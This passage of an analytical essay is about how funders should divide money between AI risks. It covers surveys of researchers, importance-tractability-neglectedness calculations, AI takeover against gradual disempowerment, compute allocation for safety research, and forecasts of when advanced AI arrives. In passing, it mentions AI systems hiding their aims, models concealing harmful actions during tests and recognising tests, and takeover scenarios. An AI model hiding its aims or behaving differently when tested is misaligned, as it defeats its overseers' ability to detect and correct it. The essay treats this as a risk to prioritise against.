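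Companies or politicians may also eventually deal with a problem for their own reasons. Customers don't want a program that deletes their files, so AI companies will work on ordinary reliability without help from charities. Candidates in the 2026 midterms campaigned on jobs and children's use of chatbots because voters cared about these issues, which gives the new Congress a reason to act.

These incentives are weaker where the harm is hard to see. Customers can leave a company over failures they notice, but not over aims that an AI system hides from them. Voters who lose their jobs will probably demand an income, and a government can pay them one without giving them any influence.

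Incentives are worst for power concentration, since the people best placed to prevent a coup may be the ones who would gain from it. Incentives can also lead to spending that works against safety. Dickens says AI companies spend most of their policy money opposing safety regulation. Counting that money as effort on AI policy would make the area look better funded, even though the spending makes progress harder.

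A risk that is neglected today can also stop being neglected before a solution is needed. The technical safety workforce doubled between 2022 and 2025, while the non-technical workforce grew fivefold. If both grew at the same rates again, there would be 1,200 technical and 2,500 non-technical workers in 2028. Someone who chose governance in 2022 because it had only a third as many people as technical research would then be in a field about twice the size of technical research.

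This objection applies more to money than to people, because a foundation can triple its giving in a year but not the number of people with ten years' experience. Early workers also train later ones, so a researcher who joined when the field had 100 people may still have been good value for money. Funders should therefore estimate how much useful work will get done before the deadline, which is often less than one would expect from the final year's budget.

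Of the five kinds of risk, power concentration looks most clearly neglected. Few funders explicitly support work on it, and although practical steps exist, the people with the most influence have little reason to take them. Gradual disempowerment also gets little work, but it's less clear what more effort would achieve. Funding for work against misuse is growing quickly, and hospitals and banks have their own reasons to defend themselves. Thousands of people work on present harms, although that doesn't mean there are enough inspectors or independent researchers. Most of the specialists work on loss of control, but they are still a tiny group compared with the people making AI more capable.

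### What AI researchers say about priorities

In 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences. Alexander reports that over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or cause an equally permanent "severe disempowerment", and that 72% wanted AI safety research to be a higher priority.

O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, which Nature covered in April 2025, seems to contradict this. In June and July 2024 they asked 4,260 AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. Power concentration got 3.9%, and disempowerment (people losing agency or meaning through automation) got 1.0%.

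The two results can both be true. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction would meet Grace's 10% mark, but she might still name fraud as her biggest worry, rather than existential risk, because she thinks AI is almost certain to increase it.

Asking about each risk separately also makes many of them look serious. In the Delphi study, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody adds safeguards. If each expert could have named only one risk, most of those 18 would have received very few votes.

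The 3.4% figure also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%. Combining it with existential risk would give at most 7.4%, since one answer could go into as many as three categories. At 7.4%, existential risk would rank fourth instead of 16th, just ahead of jobs. The person who did most of the sorting acknowledges in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories. But merging other categories changes their rank too. For example, nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

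Grace's wording has the opposite effect because it mentions extinction to people who might never have raised it themselves. "Severe disempowerment" is also broader than extinction, and some respondents may have had a permanent dictatorship in mind. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the 2023 survey, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he regretted taking part because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Grace replied that at least one survey should measure whether researchers consider existential risk a concern.

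Grace already tests some effects of wording. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she wrote, her team asked about extinction or similar outcomes in four slightly different ways in 2023. The median answer was 5% for three versions of the question and 10% for the fourth, so "Over half said at least 10%" would have been false for most versions that year. Either researchers had become more worried by 2024, or the figure comes from a version that produces higher answers.

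Differences in who answered may also explain part of the gap. Grace's team invited researchers who had published in leading conferences and journals, while O'Donovan and colleagues invited researchers who had written preprints, including social scientists and people who apply AI in other fields. Grace's team reports a 15% response rate for its 2023 survey and only 4% for O'Donovan's, but O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The higher figure is based on the 7,595 people who started the survey out of 99,516 invited, and the lower one on the 4,260 responses included in the analysis.

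Grace's result probably isn't due to worried researchers volunteering in large numbers. Her team paid participants and sent an invitation that didn't mention risk. In 2023, people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. But because some of the estimates came from people who had barely considered the question, they are better evidence that the worry is widespread than that 5% is right. AI Impacts calls them rough estimates.

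Opinion may have shifted since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. They may fear extinction, but researchers worried mainly about jobs or misinformation could also want a slowdown.

The 72% of researchers who want safety research to have a higher priority may be the most useful of these figures to a funder, since it concerns what people should do. But those researchers don't necessarily want less work on fraud or discrimination. They may also disagree about what counts as safety research, because "safety" can mean preventing a takeover or making sure that a hospital's software doesn't invent a diagnosis.

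## Calculating where extra work does the most good

A funder who knows how little effort a problem gets still has to work out what more effort would achieve. One way is to write importance, tractability and neglectedness as ratios:

- Importance is the good done per 1% of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved per 1% increase in effort.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in effort per extra dollar.

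Importance is the good done per percent of the problem solved, tractability is the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in effort, and neglectedness is the percent increase in effort per extra dollar. When the three are multiplied, the shared units cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar.

Suppose that solving a problem completely would save 50,000 lives, so solving each 1% of it would save 500. A 1% increase in effort solves 0.1% of the problem. The world spends $20 million a year on it, so an extra $1 million is a 5% increase. The extra money saves 500 × 0.1 × 5 = 250 lives, or one for every $4,000.

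The EA Forum's *ITN framework* credits Karnofsky with introducing the three factors around 2013 and Owen Cotton-Barratt with adding the ratios in late 2014. The ratios give the same answer however broadly an analyst defines the problem. If the analyst halves its scope, solving 1% of it does half as much good, but the same work solves twice the percentage. The answer is wrong only if the definition changes between factors, for instance if importance covers every danger from AI and neglectedness covers only coups.

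The multiplication is always valid, but somebody has to supply the tractability figure, and it can change as effort grows.

### When nobody knows how hard a problem is

Nobody can say, even to within a factor of ten, how much work it would take to align a superintelligence. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* offers a simple model for such cases, in which a problem stays unsolved until total effort reaches some threshold and is then completely solved. People who have no idea where the threshold is can spread their probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so that the threshold is as likely to lie between $10 million and $100 million as between $100 million and $1 billion.

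Suppose the threshold is somewhere between $10 million and $10 billion, a range of three tenfold steps. Each step has a one in three chance of containing the threshold, so each doubling of total spending adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion helps as much as going from $100 million to $200 million, but costs ten times as much.

In general, if the threshold lies between *L* and *U*, the chance of success with total effort *x* is ln(*x*/*L*) ÷ ln(*U*/*L*). The value of a little more effort is the slope of that curve, 1 ÷ (*x* ln(*U*/*L*)), which falls as 1/*x* because ln(*U*/*L*) is constant. In the example, an extra $1 million adds 0.14 percentage points to the chance of success if the total is $100 million, and 0.014 points if it is $1 billion. The total includes everything people will have spent by the time they need the solution, not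 just what they have spent so far.

Logarithmic returns also limit how much tractability can vary, according to *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*. Suppose that doubling the effort on a typical problem gives a 10% chance of solving it. Doubling the effort on a problem ten times as tractable would almost certainly solve it, and funders rarely find such problems. For a problem one-tenth as tractable, even a thousandfold increase in effort would give only a 10% chance of a solution, and few problems that people seriously consider are that hard.

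One commenter on that post called logarithmic returns an "ignorance prior", a starting guess for people who know almost nothing about a problem's structure. They should replace it when they have better information. When COVID-19 appeared, for example, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because billions of people needed doses. If a problem may be impossible to solve, the funder should also multiply the value of the work by the chance that a solution exists. Or people may not know where to begin, which is why physicists don't work on teleportation even though it is extremely neglected.

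Alignment fits the model fairly well, since it is a research problem of unknown difficulty. Recovering stolen wages doesn't fit, because a legal clinic's hundredth case costs about as much as its tenth and helps about as many people. As long as there are more victims than lawyers, the value of the next case hardly depends on how many cases other clinics have won, so neglectedness is a much weaker reason to choose between problems of this kind. Gradual disempowerment may be like teleportation, since nobody yet has a plausible plan for stopping it.

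### Preparing for AI that comes early or late

The best-known use of this reasoning in AI safety is in Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). He asked whether researchers should prepare for human-level AI arriving within 20 years or in 20 to 70 years. Almost everyone then thought the later dates much more likely. But if AI came early, fewer people would have had time to work on making it safe, so each person's contribution would matter more.

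His model of direct work starts from the chance *p* of facing a problem, multiplied by the chance that a bit more work solves it. Under logarithmic returns, the chance that more work solves it is proportional to *n*/*r*. Here *r* is all the work the problem will have received by the time people need a solution, and *n* is how relevant today's work will turn out to be. Dividing the value of work on the early case by the value of work on the late case gives:

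(*p* early ÷ *p* late) × (*n* early ÷ *n* late) × (*r* late ÷ *r* early)

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median estimate was that the early case is 0.22 times as likely as the late one. Today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, because researchers can see the near future more clearly, and the late case would eventually receive 10 times as much work. Multiplying these ratios gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra year of work would do about three times as much good on the early case as on the late one.

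In this model, work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted that, so he built a growth model in which today's work attracts more. Each field grows exponentially from the work it already has, so 1% more work now means 1% more at every later date. Under logarithmic returns, 1% more work is worth the same whenever the deadline falls. The future total and relevance therefore drop out of the formula. The value of extra work depends instead on how much work each problem has had so far, because that determines how large a percentage one more year of work adds. The median colleague thought the late case had received three times as much work as the early case. The ratio is then 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the late case about 1.5 times as valuable.

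An invented example shows where the disagreement comes from. Suppose researchers have done 100 years of work on the early case and 300 on the late one, and that these totals will reach 1,000 and 10,000 by the time AI arrives.

| One extra year of work now | Early case | Late case | Early ÷ late |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Increase in the final total if it attracts no further work | 0.1% | 0.01% | 10 |
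| Increase in the final total if the field grows in proportion | 1% | 0.33% | 3 |

If a year of work attracts nobody to the field, it will be a tiny share of all the work eventually done on the late case. If it makes the field grow in proportion, its contribution grows along with everyone else's, and a long wait no longer shrinks its share. The direct model suits someone writing a technical paper that few will read, while someone who runs a training programme for new researchers is closer to the growth model.

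Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie somewhere between them. He concluded that neither case beats the other by several orders of magnitude, and that there was a weak reason to shift effort towards the early one. The estimates can support little more than that, since only five people estimated how much more work the late case would receive, and their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30 times. At 1.4, with the other medians unchanged, the direct model gives 0.46, which favours the late case. Cotton-Barratt also warned that the results depended quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns.

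The inputs date from 2015. "Within 20 years" meant by 2035, which is now less than a decade away, and the field has grown from a handful of people to hundreds. Even the growth model, which is the less favourable of the two to the early case, favours that case once it is more than a third as likely as the late case. This means a probability above 25% if the late case has the rest. But the amount of work on each case has also changed, so anyone using the formula today needs new figures for every term.

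### Takeover against slow loss of influence

The same method can compare two risks instead of two dates. Suppose, using illustrative values rather than estimates, that the chance of an AI takeover (*a*) is 20%, and that the chance of people slowly and permanently losing their influence if there is no takeover (*b*) is 10%. Suppose also that both outcomes are equally bad. The chance of a good outcome is then (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), or 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Work on *a* has takeover impact and work on *b* has trajectory impact.

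This calculation assumes that a given percentage increase in effort removes the same fraction of either risk. If 1% more effort removes 0.1% of a risk, then 1% more work on takeover lowers *a* from 20% to 19.98%. This matters only in the 90% of cases where slow loss doesn't ruin the future, so it adds 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome. One per cent more work on slow loss lowers *b* from 10% to 9.99%, which matters only in the 80% of cases without a takeover, so it adds 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 points.

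If the risk of takeover is 20% and the risk of slow loss is 10%, a 1% increase in work on takeover does 2.25 times as much good as a 1% increase in work on slow loss. This is the ratio of the odds of the two risks, which are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 for takeover and 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.111 for slow loss. But a 1% increase costs more on the problem that already gets more money, so the next dollar does equal good on both when takeover gets 2.25 times as much money as slow loss, a split of about 69% to 31%.

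If takeover work actually gets ten times as much money as work on slow loss, a dollar increases work on slow loss by a ten times larger percentage. The next dollar therefore does 10 ÷ 2.25 = 4.4 times as much good on slow loss, even though takeover is twice as likely. If slow loss is less than 22.5% as tractable as takeover, the next dollar does more good on takeover.

The advantage of funding work on slow loss shrinks as the grant gets larger. Suppose takeover work gets $1 billion a year and work on slow loss gets $100 million, and each doubling of effort on either risk cuts that risk by a tenth. Another $100 million for slow loss doubles the effort and cuts *b* from 10% to 9%, which raises the chance of a good outcome from 72% to 72.8%. The same money spent on takeover would raise it to about 72.3%, so the grant does about three times as much good on slow loss. The next dollar would continue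 to do more good there until slow loss had about $360 million a year. That is less than 31% of the total, because *b* would have fallen by then.

| Takeover risk | Slow loss if no takeover | Tractability of slow loss relative to takeover | Best share for takeover | Good done by the next dollar on slow loss relative to takeover, if takeover gets ten times the effort |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 10% | 1 | 69% | 4.4 |
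| 50% | 10% | 1 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 5% | 10% | 1 | 32% | 21 |
| 20% | 30% | 1 | 37% | 17 |
| 20% | 2% | 1 | 92% | 0.8 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.5 | 82% | 2.2 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.1 | 96% | 0.4 |

The table shows the risks that remain once the money is in place. Suppose someone puts the chance of takeover at 50%, about the level of Christiano's warning for development at full speed. If takeover really received ten times as much effort as slow loss, even that person would find the next dollar slightly better spent on slow loss, despite wanting 90% of the total to go to takeover. People can therefore agree about the next grant even if they disagree about the ideal division.

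Tractability is the weakest input. Changing it by a factor of ten can turn a clear advantage for slow loss into a clear disadvantage, and logarithmic returns easily allow a difference that large. The lack of a plan for gradual disempowerment suggests that its tractability is low. But only the ratio between the two risks' tractability matters here, and tractability may be low for takeover too, since Christiano doesn't think any current approach to controlling superintelligence is more likely than not to work.

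The best split also depends on whether a 1% rise in effort cuts each risk by the same fraction or by the same number of percentage points. If it cuts each by the same number of percentage points, the best split is about 53% for takeover and 47% for slow loss. If takeover already received ten times as much effort as slow loss, the next dollar would then do 8.9 times as much good on slow loss. There is no strong reason to prefer either assumption. Cutting each risk by the same fraction makes sense if safety work stops a certain proportion of disasters, however many there are.

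### How people divide money between existential risks

The chance of surviving several independent risks is the product of the chances of surviving each. A small improvement against the deadliest risk can therefore do more good than a much larger one against another, as Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) showed in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 3.6% (9% × 40%), while raising the 40% to 80% makes it only 3.2% (4% × 80%). Other things being equal, the danger that people are least likely to survive deserves more money.

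Elga and colleagues then asked 2,072 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three such dangers. On average, people spread the money more evenly than they should have and gave too little to the dangers with the lowest chance of survival. Describing the options differently didn't help. The researchers suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on overall risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one at a time.

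This is weak evidence that foundations spread their money too widely. The participants were members of the public, and the exercise assumed that each dollar spent on a danger helps as much as the one before. When returns diminish, a more even division is often correct. Multiplying also makes little difference unless survival is unlikely. In an online discussion of the study, Elga calculated that lowering a danger with a 90% chance of survival is only 10% more valuable than lowering one with a 99% chance by the same amount. In the takeover example, cutting the chance of takeover by a percentage point is worth 12.5% more than cutting the chance of slow loss by a point, a difference that would rarely decide a grant.

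### When the two risks are connected

The chance *b* applies only to futures without a takeover, so (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) is correct whether or not the risks are independent. If they are connected, work on one may also reduce the other, which could change how much the work achieves.

Weak institutions make a takeover harder to prevent, for instance by letting developers race. Suppose 1% more work on slow loss also removes 0.05% of the takeover risk, half as much as 1% more takeover work would. The extra work then reduces takeover risk by 0.009 percentage points, on top of the 0.008 points it already takes off the risk of slow loss. If takeover receives ten times as much effort as slow loss, the next dollar does 9.4 times as much good on slow loss, up from 4.4. Alignment work can also reduce slow loss, since trustworthy AI advisers could warn people that they are losing influence. If takeover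 work reduced slow loss at half the rate that slow-loss work does, that effect alone would lower the 4.4 to 3.6.

The risks can also overlap without either causing the other. Suppose a funder estimates a 10% chance of slow loss across all futures, including those with a takeover. *Optimal Prevention for Multiple Risks* (Courbage, Loubergé and Peter, 2017) describes such overlap with a number *k*. If the risks have probabilities *p* and *q*, the chance of both is *kpq* and the chance of neither is 1 − *p* − *q* + *kpq*. A *k* of 1 means the risks are independent.

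If takeover has a 20% chance and slow loss has a 10% chance, the chance of both is 2% if they are independent and 6% if *k* is 3. In the ‌second case, most of the futures with slow loss would be lost to a takeover anyway. Holding *k* fixed at 3, cutting the chance of slow loss by one percentage point adds only 0.4 points to the chance of a good outcome, compared with 0.7 for the same cut to the chance of takeover. The best split then puts 78% of spending on takeover, and the advantage of the next dollar on slow loss falls to 2.9. If *k* is 5, slow loss never happens without a takeover, so preventing only slow loss doesn't raise the chance of a good outcome.

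Courbage and colleagues found that when two risks become more dependent, a cautious person spends more on prevention in total, though perhaps less on one of the two. This result applies to ordinary losses such as a flood and a car accident, where suffering both is much worse than suffering either. It doesn't apply to existential risks, because if a takeover has already ruined the future, a slow loss of influence can hardly make it worse. More overlap between existential risks therefore lowers the value of reducing either one by itself.

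A funder therefore needs to know why the risks occur together. If slow erosion helps to cause takeovers, the link favours work on erosion. If the two occur in the same futures but neither causes the other, the link favours work on preventing takeover. If competition between developers drives both, the best project may be one that reduces the competition.

### The missing number

All of these calculations need a figure for how much risk a unit of safety work removes. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, states in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (November 2026) that nobody has measured it. That paper and its companion on computing power, published the same month, are useful partly because they show what a careful modeller has to assume instead.

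The paper on pacing considers a government that promises to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a ceiling, and to delay no stage of AI progress by more than a year, so that a foreign rival can't overtake it. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger.

Gan infers that speed from two judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If AI development proceeds at full speed, AI goes from automating all software engineering to beating the best human experts at nearly everything in 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If outside assessors limit each company's risk, the chance falls to about 40%. Gan treats these limits as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual level, and works out how productive the research must be to explain the drop in risk.

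The calculation uses cumulative hazard, a running total of danger *H* that gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*). A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a hazard of 1.386 and a 40% chance to 0.511. The pause itself adds 0.018, because the first model is a little dangerous even while nobody improves it. To keep the total at 0.511, the year of research must cut the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, which means cutting it by 8.3% each month.

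The 8.3% comes entirely from the two judgments and Gan's interpretation of them, and is not a separate finding. If the forecasters had said 60% instead of 40%, the same calculation would give about 3.6%. Gan says the figures show what the judgments imply and are not estimates.

The paper's main result shows why the missing number matters for policy. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research has to halve the danger almost six times. At the fitted speed, with every chip working on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. The government has 30 months, 18 for normal development and 12 of permitted delay. If research is less than 57% as productive as the fitted figure, no policy can keep both promises. Gan has a workable plan only above 69%. It starts with up to a year of only safety research,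 then repeats the normal path of development with the larger supply of chips available by then. At 69%, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. A government that can't rule out very unproductive research has to give up one of the promises or accept that it may break one.

The companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), examines where the computing power for extra safety research should come from. It starts with a laboratory that uses 50% of its computing power to make AI more capable, 5% for safety and 45% to serve customers. The 5% is a reference value, which the paper labels "assumed", and not a measurement of what laboratories do or a recommendation. The nearest real figure Gan gives is from Anthropic, where safety used about 6% of research computing in one week of 2026. Safety's share of all the company's computing would be smaller, because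 the total also includes computing used to serve customers.

The reference share of 5% affects the results because the 8.3% a month is the progress safety research makes at that share. If the true share were 2.5%, the same progress would come from half as many chips. Gan also assumes that half of this progress needs no dedicated computing power, because a laboratory learns from watching the models it has already released. The other half rises with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

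Under these assumptions, taking computing power from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25% instead, it falls to 14%. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months' service. For the same loss of service, also taking some computing power from capability research improves the result by less than one percentage point. The conclusion depends on customers being able to use the chips freed when capability research finishes, and on the assumed split of computing power. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at most 27% to 38% of its spending on computing power goes to serving paying customers. At the low end of that range, Gan finds that taking computing power from capability research sacrifices less.

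The result in the takeover example depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If the fraction of risk removed instead rises with the square root of effort, marginal value falls more slowly as a field grows. A problem with a tenth of the effort then has an advantage of √10, or about 3.2, instead of 10. The next dollar would do 1.4 times as much good on slow loss as on takeover, instead of 4.4 times, and slow loss would lose its lead if it were less than 71% as tractable. Nobody has the data to tell which curve is more accurate.

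Laboratories could collect some evidence by training otherwise similar models with different amounts of safety research behind them and counting how often each hides a harmful action in the same tests. If doubling the research halved the rate, that would show how quickly returns diminish on those tests. It would not show how much the chance of a takeover had fallen, because models can recognise tests and a takeover may depend on rarer behaviour. To study the slow loss of human influence, researchers would first have to agree on what to count.

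## How the arrival date of advanced AI changes the allocation

If AI transforms the world in 2028, slow changes in society have little time to do damage first, and slow remedies have little time to work. Suppose an AI inspectorate needs two years to get through the legislature and three more to hire people who understand the models. It would open in late 2031, years too late. If the transformation comes in 2045 instead, the inspectorate could have more than a decade of experience by then. It would also have more to do, because ordinary automation would have had almost twenty years to reduce people's influence.

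If advanced AI arrives early, slow societal risks shrink less than the value of slow remedies for them. Companies and governments could replace people mostly after it arrives, and they might do so quickly because it could do almost any job. Someone who expects advanced AI in 2028 therefore still has to worry about how much influence people will have in 2035, but needs projects that produce results by 2028. The arrival date matters least for work on present harms. For example, a legal clinic that recovers a worker's unpaid wages this year helps her regardless of when advanced AI arrives.

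Cotton-Barratt's models of early and late arrival compare how likely each case is and how much safety work it will receive. They leave out how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover, which may also depend on when advanced AI arrives.

### The rectangle

Mia Taylor and William MacAskill added that term in January 2026 in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough note from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. Their argument is easiest to follow with a rectangle whose height is the chance of avoiding an AI takeover and whose width is the value of the future if there is no takeover. The rectangle's area is the expected value of the future.

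Work with takeover impact raises the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, and work with trajectory impact raises the value of a future without one. Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 80%, and a future without one is worth 50 on a scale where the best possible future is worth 100. If a future with a takeover is worth 0, the expected value is 80% × 50 = 40. Raising the chance to 82% adds 2% × 50 = 1, while raising the value to 52 adds 80% × 2 = 1.6.

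The good done by lowering the risk of takeover depends on the size of the reduction and on how valuable the future would be without a takeover. People who argue about timelines usually consider only how far they could lower the risk in each scenario. But if the future would be twice as valuable in one scenario, the same reduction in risk does twice as much good there.

Taylor and MacAskill compare three dates by which AI might do all AI research without human help: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In the 2027 scenario, an American company very probably builds such AI, progress then speeds up sharply, and the rest of the world looks much as it does today. In the 2045 scenario, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and AI has been part of the economy for years.

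### What a future without takeover is worth

To estimate the width of the rectangle at each date, Taylor and MacAskill assume that almost all the value lies in "near-best" futures, and that any of a few kinds of failure would rule out such a future. Their estimate is then a product of probabilities, each conditional on no takeover and on none of the failures in the rows above it.

| Chance of | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
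|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Avoiding extreme power concentration | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Empowering people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Published product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
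| Recalculated product | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Taylor estimates the risk of extreme power concentration, in which fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources, by first considering which country would gain a decisive advantage over all the others. If advanced AI arrives in 2027, she gives China a 10% chance of leading and the United States 85%. She puts the risk of extreme concentration at about 50% if China leads, and the risk of a coup at 22% if the United States does. The total risk is 0.10 × 50% + 0.85 × 22%, or about 24%, leaving a 76% chance of avoiding extreme concentration. For 2035, she raises China's chance to 30% but lowers the US coup risk to 10% because of slower progress and better preparation, so the total risk falls slightly. For 2045, she raises China's chance to 50%, and the total risk goes back up.

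The other catastrophes are mainly wars and engineered pandemics. Their risk grows a little with each extra year before people have strong AI defences, but this hardly affects the result.

Most of the gap between the two forecasters comes from the third row. A person's values are "good enough" here if careful reflection would lead that person to something close to the best values. MacAskill gives some weight to the idea that only people already sympathetic to broadly utilitarian views would qualify, which is why his figures are so low. Both expect 2035 to be the best date. Taylor worries that people would lock in hastily chosen values if AI came in 2027, and MacAskill thinks people with good values are much less likely to end up in power if China leads.

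Reflection fails if, for example, persuasive AI corrupts people's values or a government suppresses an important idea. Bargaining fails if people with different values can't reach agreements that leave room for the best of those values. Taylor gave a low figure for 2045 out of fear that AI-made ideologies would change people's values in ways they wouldn't endorse. MacAskill says he is especially unsure about his numbers in this row.

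Taylor's published total for 2045 is 0.14, but her factors multiply to about 0.157 (0.75 × 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.40). On her published totals, a future without takeover is worth 93% more if advanced AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2045. The corrected figure is about 75%. MacAskill's total for 2045 is also off, by 0.001. Neither correction changes the order of the dates.

The note attributes the lower value of early arrival mainly to extreme power concentration, but the table only partly supports this. When arrival moves from 2027 to 2035, the change in the power concentration row raises Taylor's total by about 5%, compared with 14% for the values row and 10% for the last row. MacAskill's numbers follow the same pattern. But power concentration also affects the values row, because a hundred rulers are less likely than a million voters to include anyone with good values.

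Taylor and MacAskill acknowledge that these estimates are guesses. They initially expected the future to be worth more if AI came later, but now think that a slightly different model, or making the estimates "on a different day", could easily have put 2027 first. If MacAskill raised his estimate for good enough values in 2027 from 16% to 25%, that date would tie with 2035. Taylor would have to raise hers from 57% to about 75%. MacAskill's nine-point change would be unremarkable, since his estimate and Taylor's already differ by 41 percentage points.

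The result also depends on the funder caring mostly about near-best futures. A funder who would be content with a future free of dictatorship and mass death could ignore the last two rows. Without those rows, the figures for the three dates are within 10% of one another for both forecasters, and the arrival date matters for takeover work almost entirely because it changes how much risk that work can remove.

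### From value to leverage

Forethought estimates that lowering takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as lowering it by 1.3 points in the 2027 scenario using Taylor's numbers, or 1.5 points using MacAskill's. Whether someone can achieve that much larger a reduction in the 2027 scenario depends on what they can contribute.

Taylor and MacAskill think it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers can have more impact if advanced AI comes soon, because they can start immediately and few other people will have had time to work on the problem. Money is harder to use quickly. New organisations take time to set up and researchers take time to train, so nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in two years. In a longer, slower transition, funders might also be able to pay for AI systems that do research, and copying a good one would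 be far easier than hiring another human. The effective altruism movement, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would be two to six times as large after eight more years.

They conclude that work against takeover probably has the most leverage if AI research is fully automated in 2 to 10 years, with direct work most valuable near the start of that range and funding near the end. Trajectory work probably has the most leverage if full automation takes more than 10 years.

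The conclusion about trajectory work is weaker. It assumes that people are more likely to avoid a takeover when they have longer to prepare, which makes improvements to the future more likely to matter. But if the chance of avoiding a takeover were 50% with early arrival and 80% with late arrival, trajectory work would be only 1.6 times as valuable with late arrival. Taylor and MacAskill say they don't know whether people could improve the future more or less in the late scenario. People would understand the problems better but have less influence over AI projects, especially if governments or Chinese companies ran them. If the improvement people could achieve fell by half, that would outweigh this gain.

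Researchers also have to weight leverage by probability. A researcher who thinks advanced AI is twice as likely to arrive in 2027 as in 2035 should target the 2027 scenario, even if she could remove only about three quarters as much risk there as in the 2035 scenario.

### Planning for dates decades apart

In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that informed people disagree so much about when advanced AI will arrive that everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of dates, rather than start by choosing between short and long timelines. He forecasts when AI will be able to take over the world if misaligned and will double the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years.

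Even people known for short timelines have given wide ranges for when advanced AI will arrive. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work implied a 28% chance during the then-current presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. On that forecast, a planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

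Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge against advanced AI arriving early by giving that possibility more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. A minister who is unsure of the date shouldn't plan only for the most convenient one, just as a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year must still prepare for an eruption.

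He suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early arrival. Dickens disagreed in a comment on the essay, saying he had seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment if AI came soon.

Ord's main example of slow work worth doing is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI by then at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its value.

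That figure is somewhat too high, because a book that starts to matter in year five has little time to influence anything if AI arrives in year six. By Ord's estimates, the chance that AI hasn't arrived falls from 80% after five years to 50% after twelve. If the book would have had its influence evenly over those seven years, it keeps closer to 65% of that influence in expectation. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should still stick with it about half the time.

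Longer timelines also change which plans make sense. By 2035, different companies could be leading AI development, the public could have reacted strongly against AI, and American export controls might have pushed China to build a better chip industry of its own. Ord therefore discounts plans that rely on the people now in charge, and warns against predictions that would discredit the field if the next few years passed quietly.

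### Aiming at early arrival anyway

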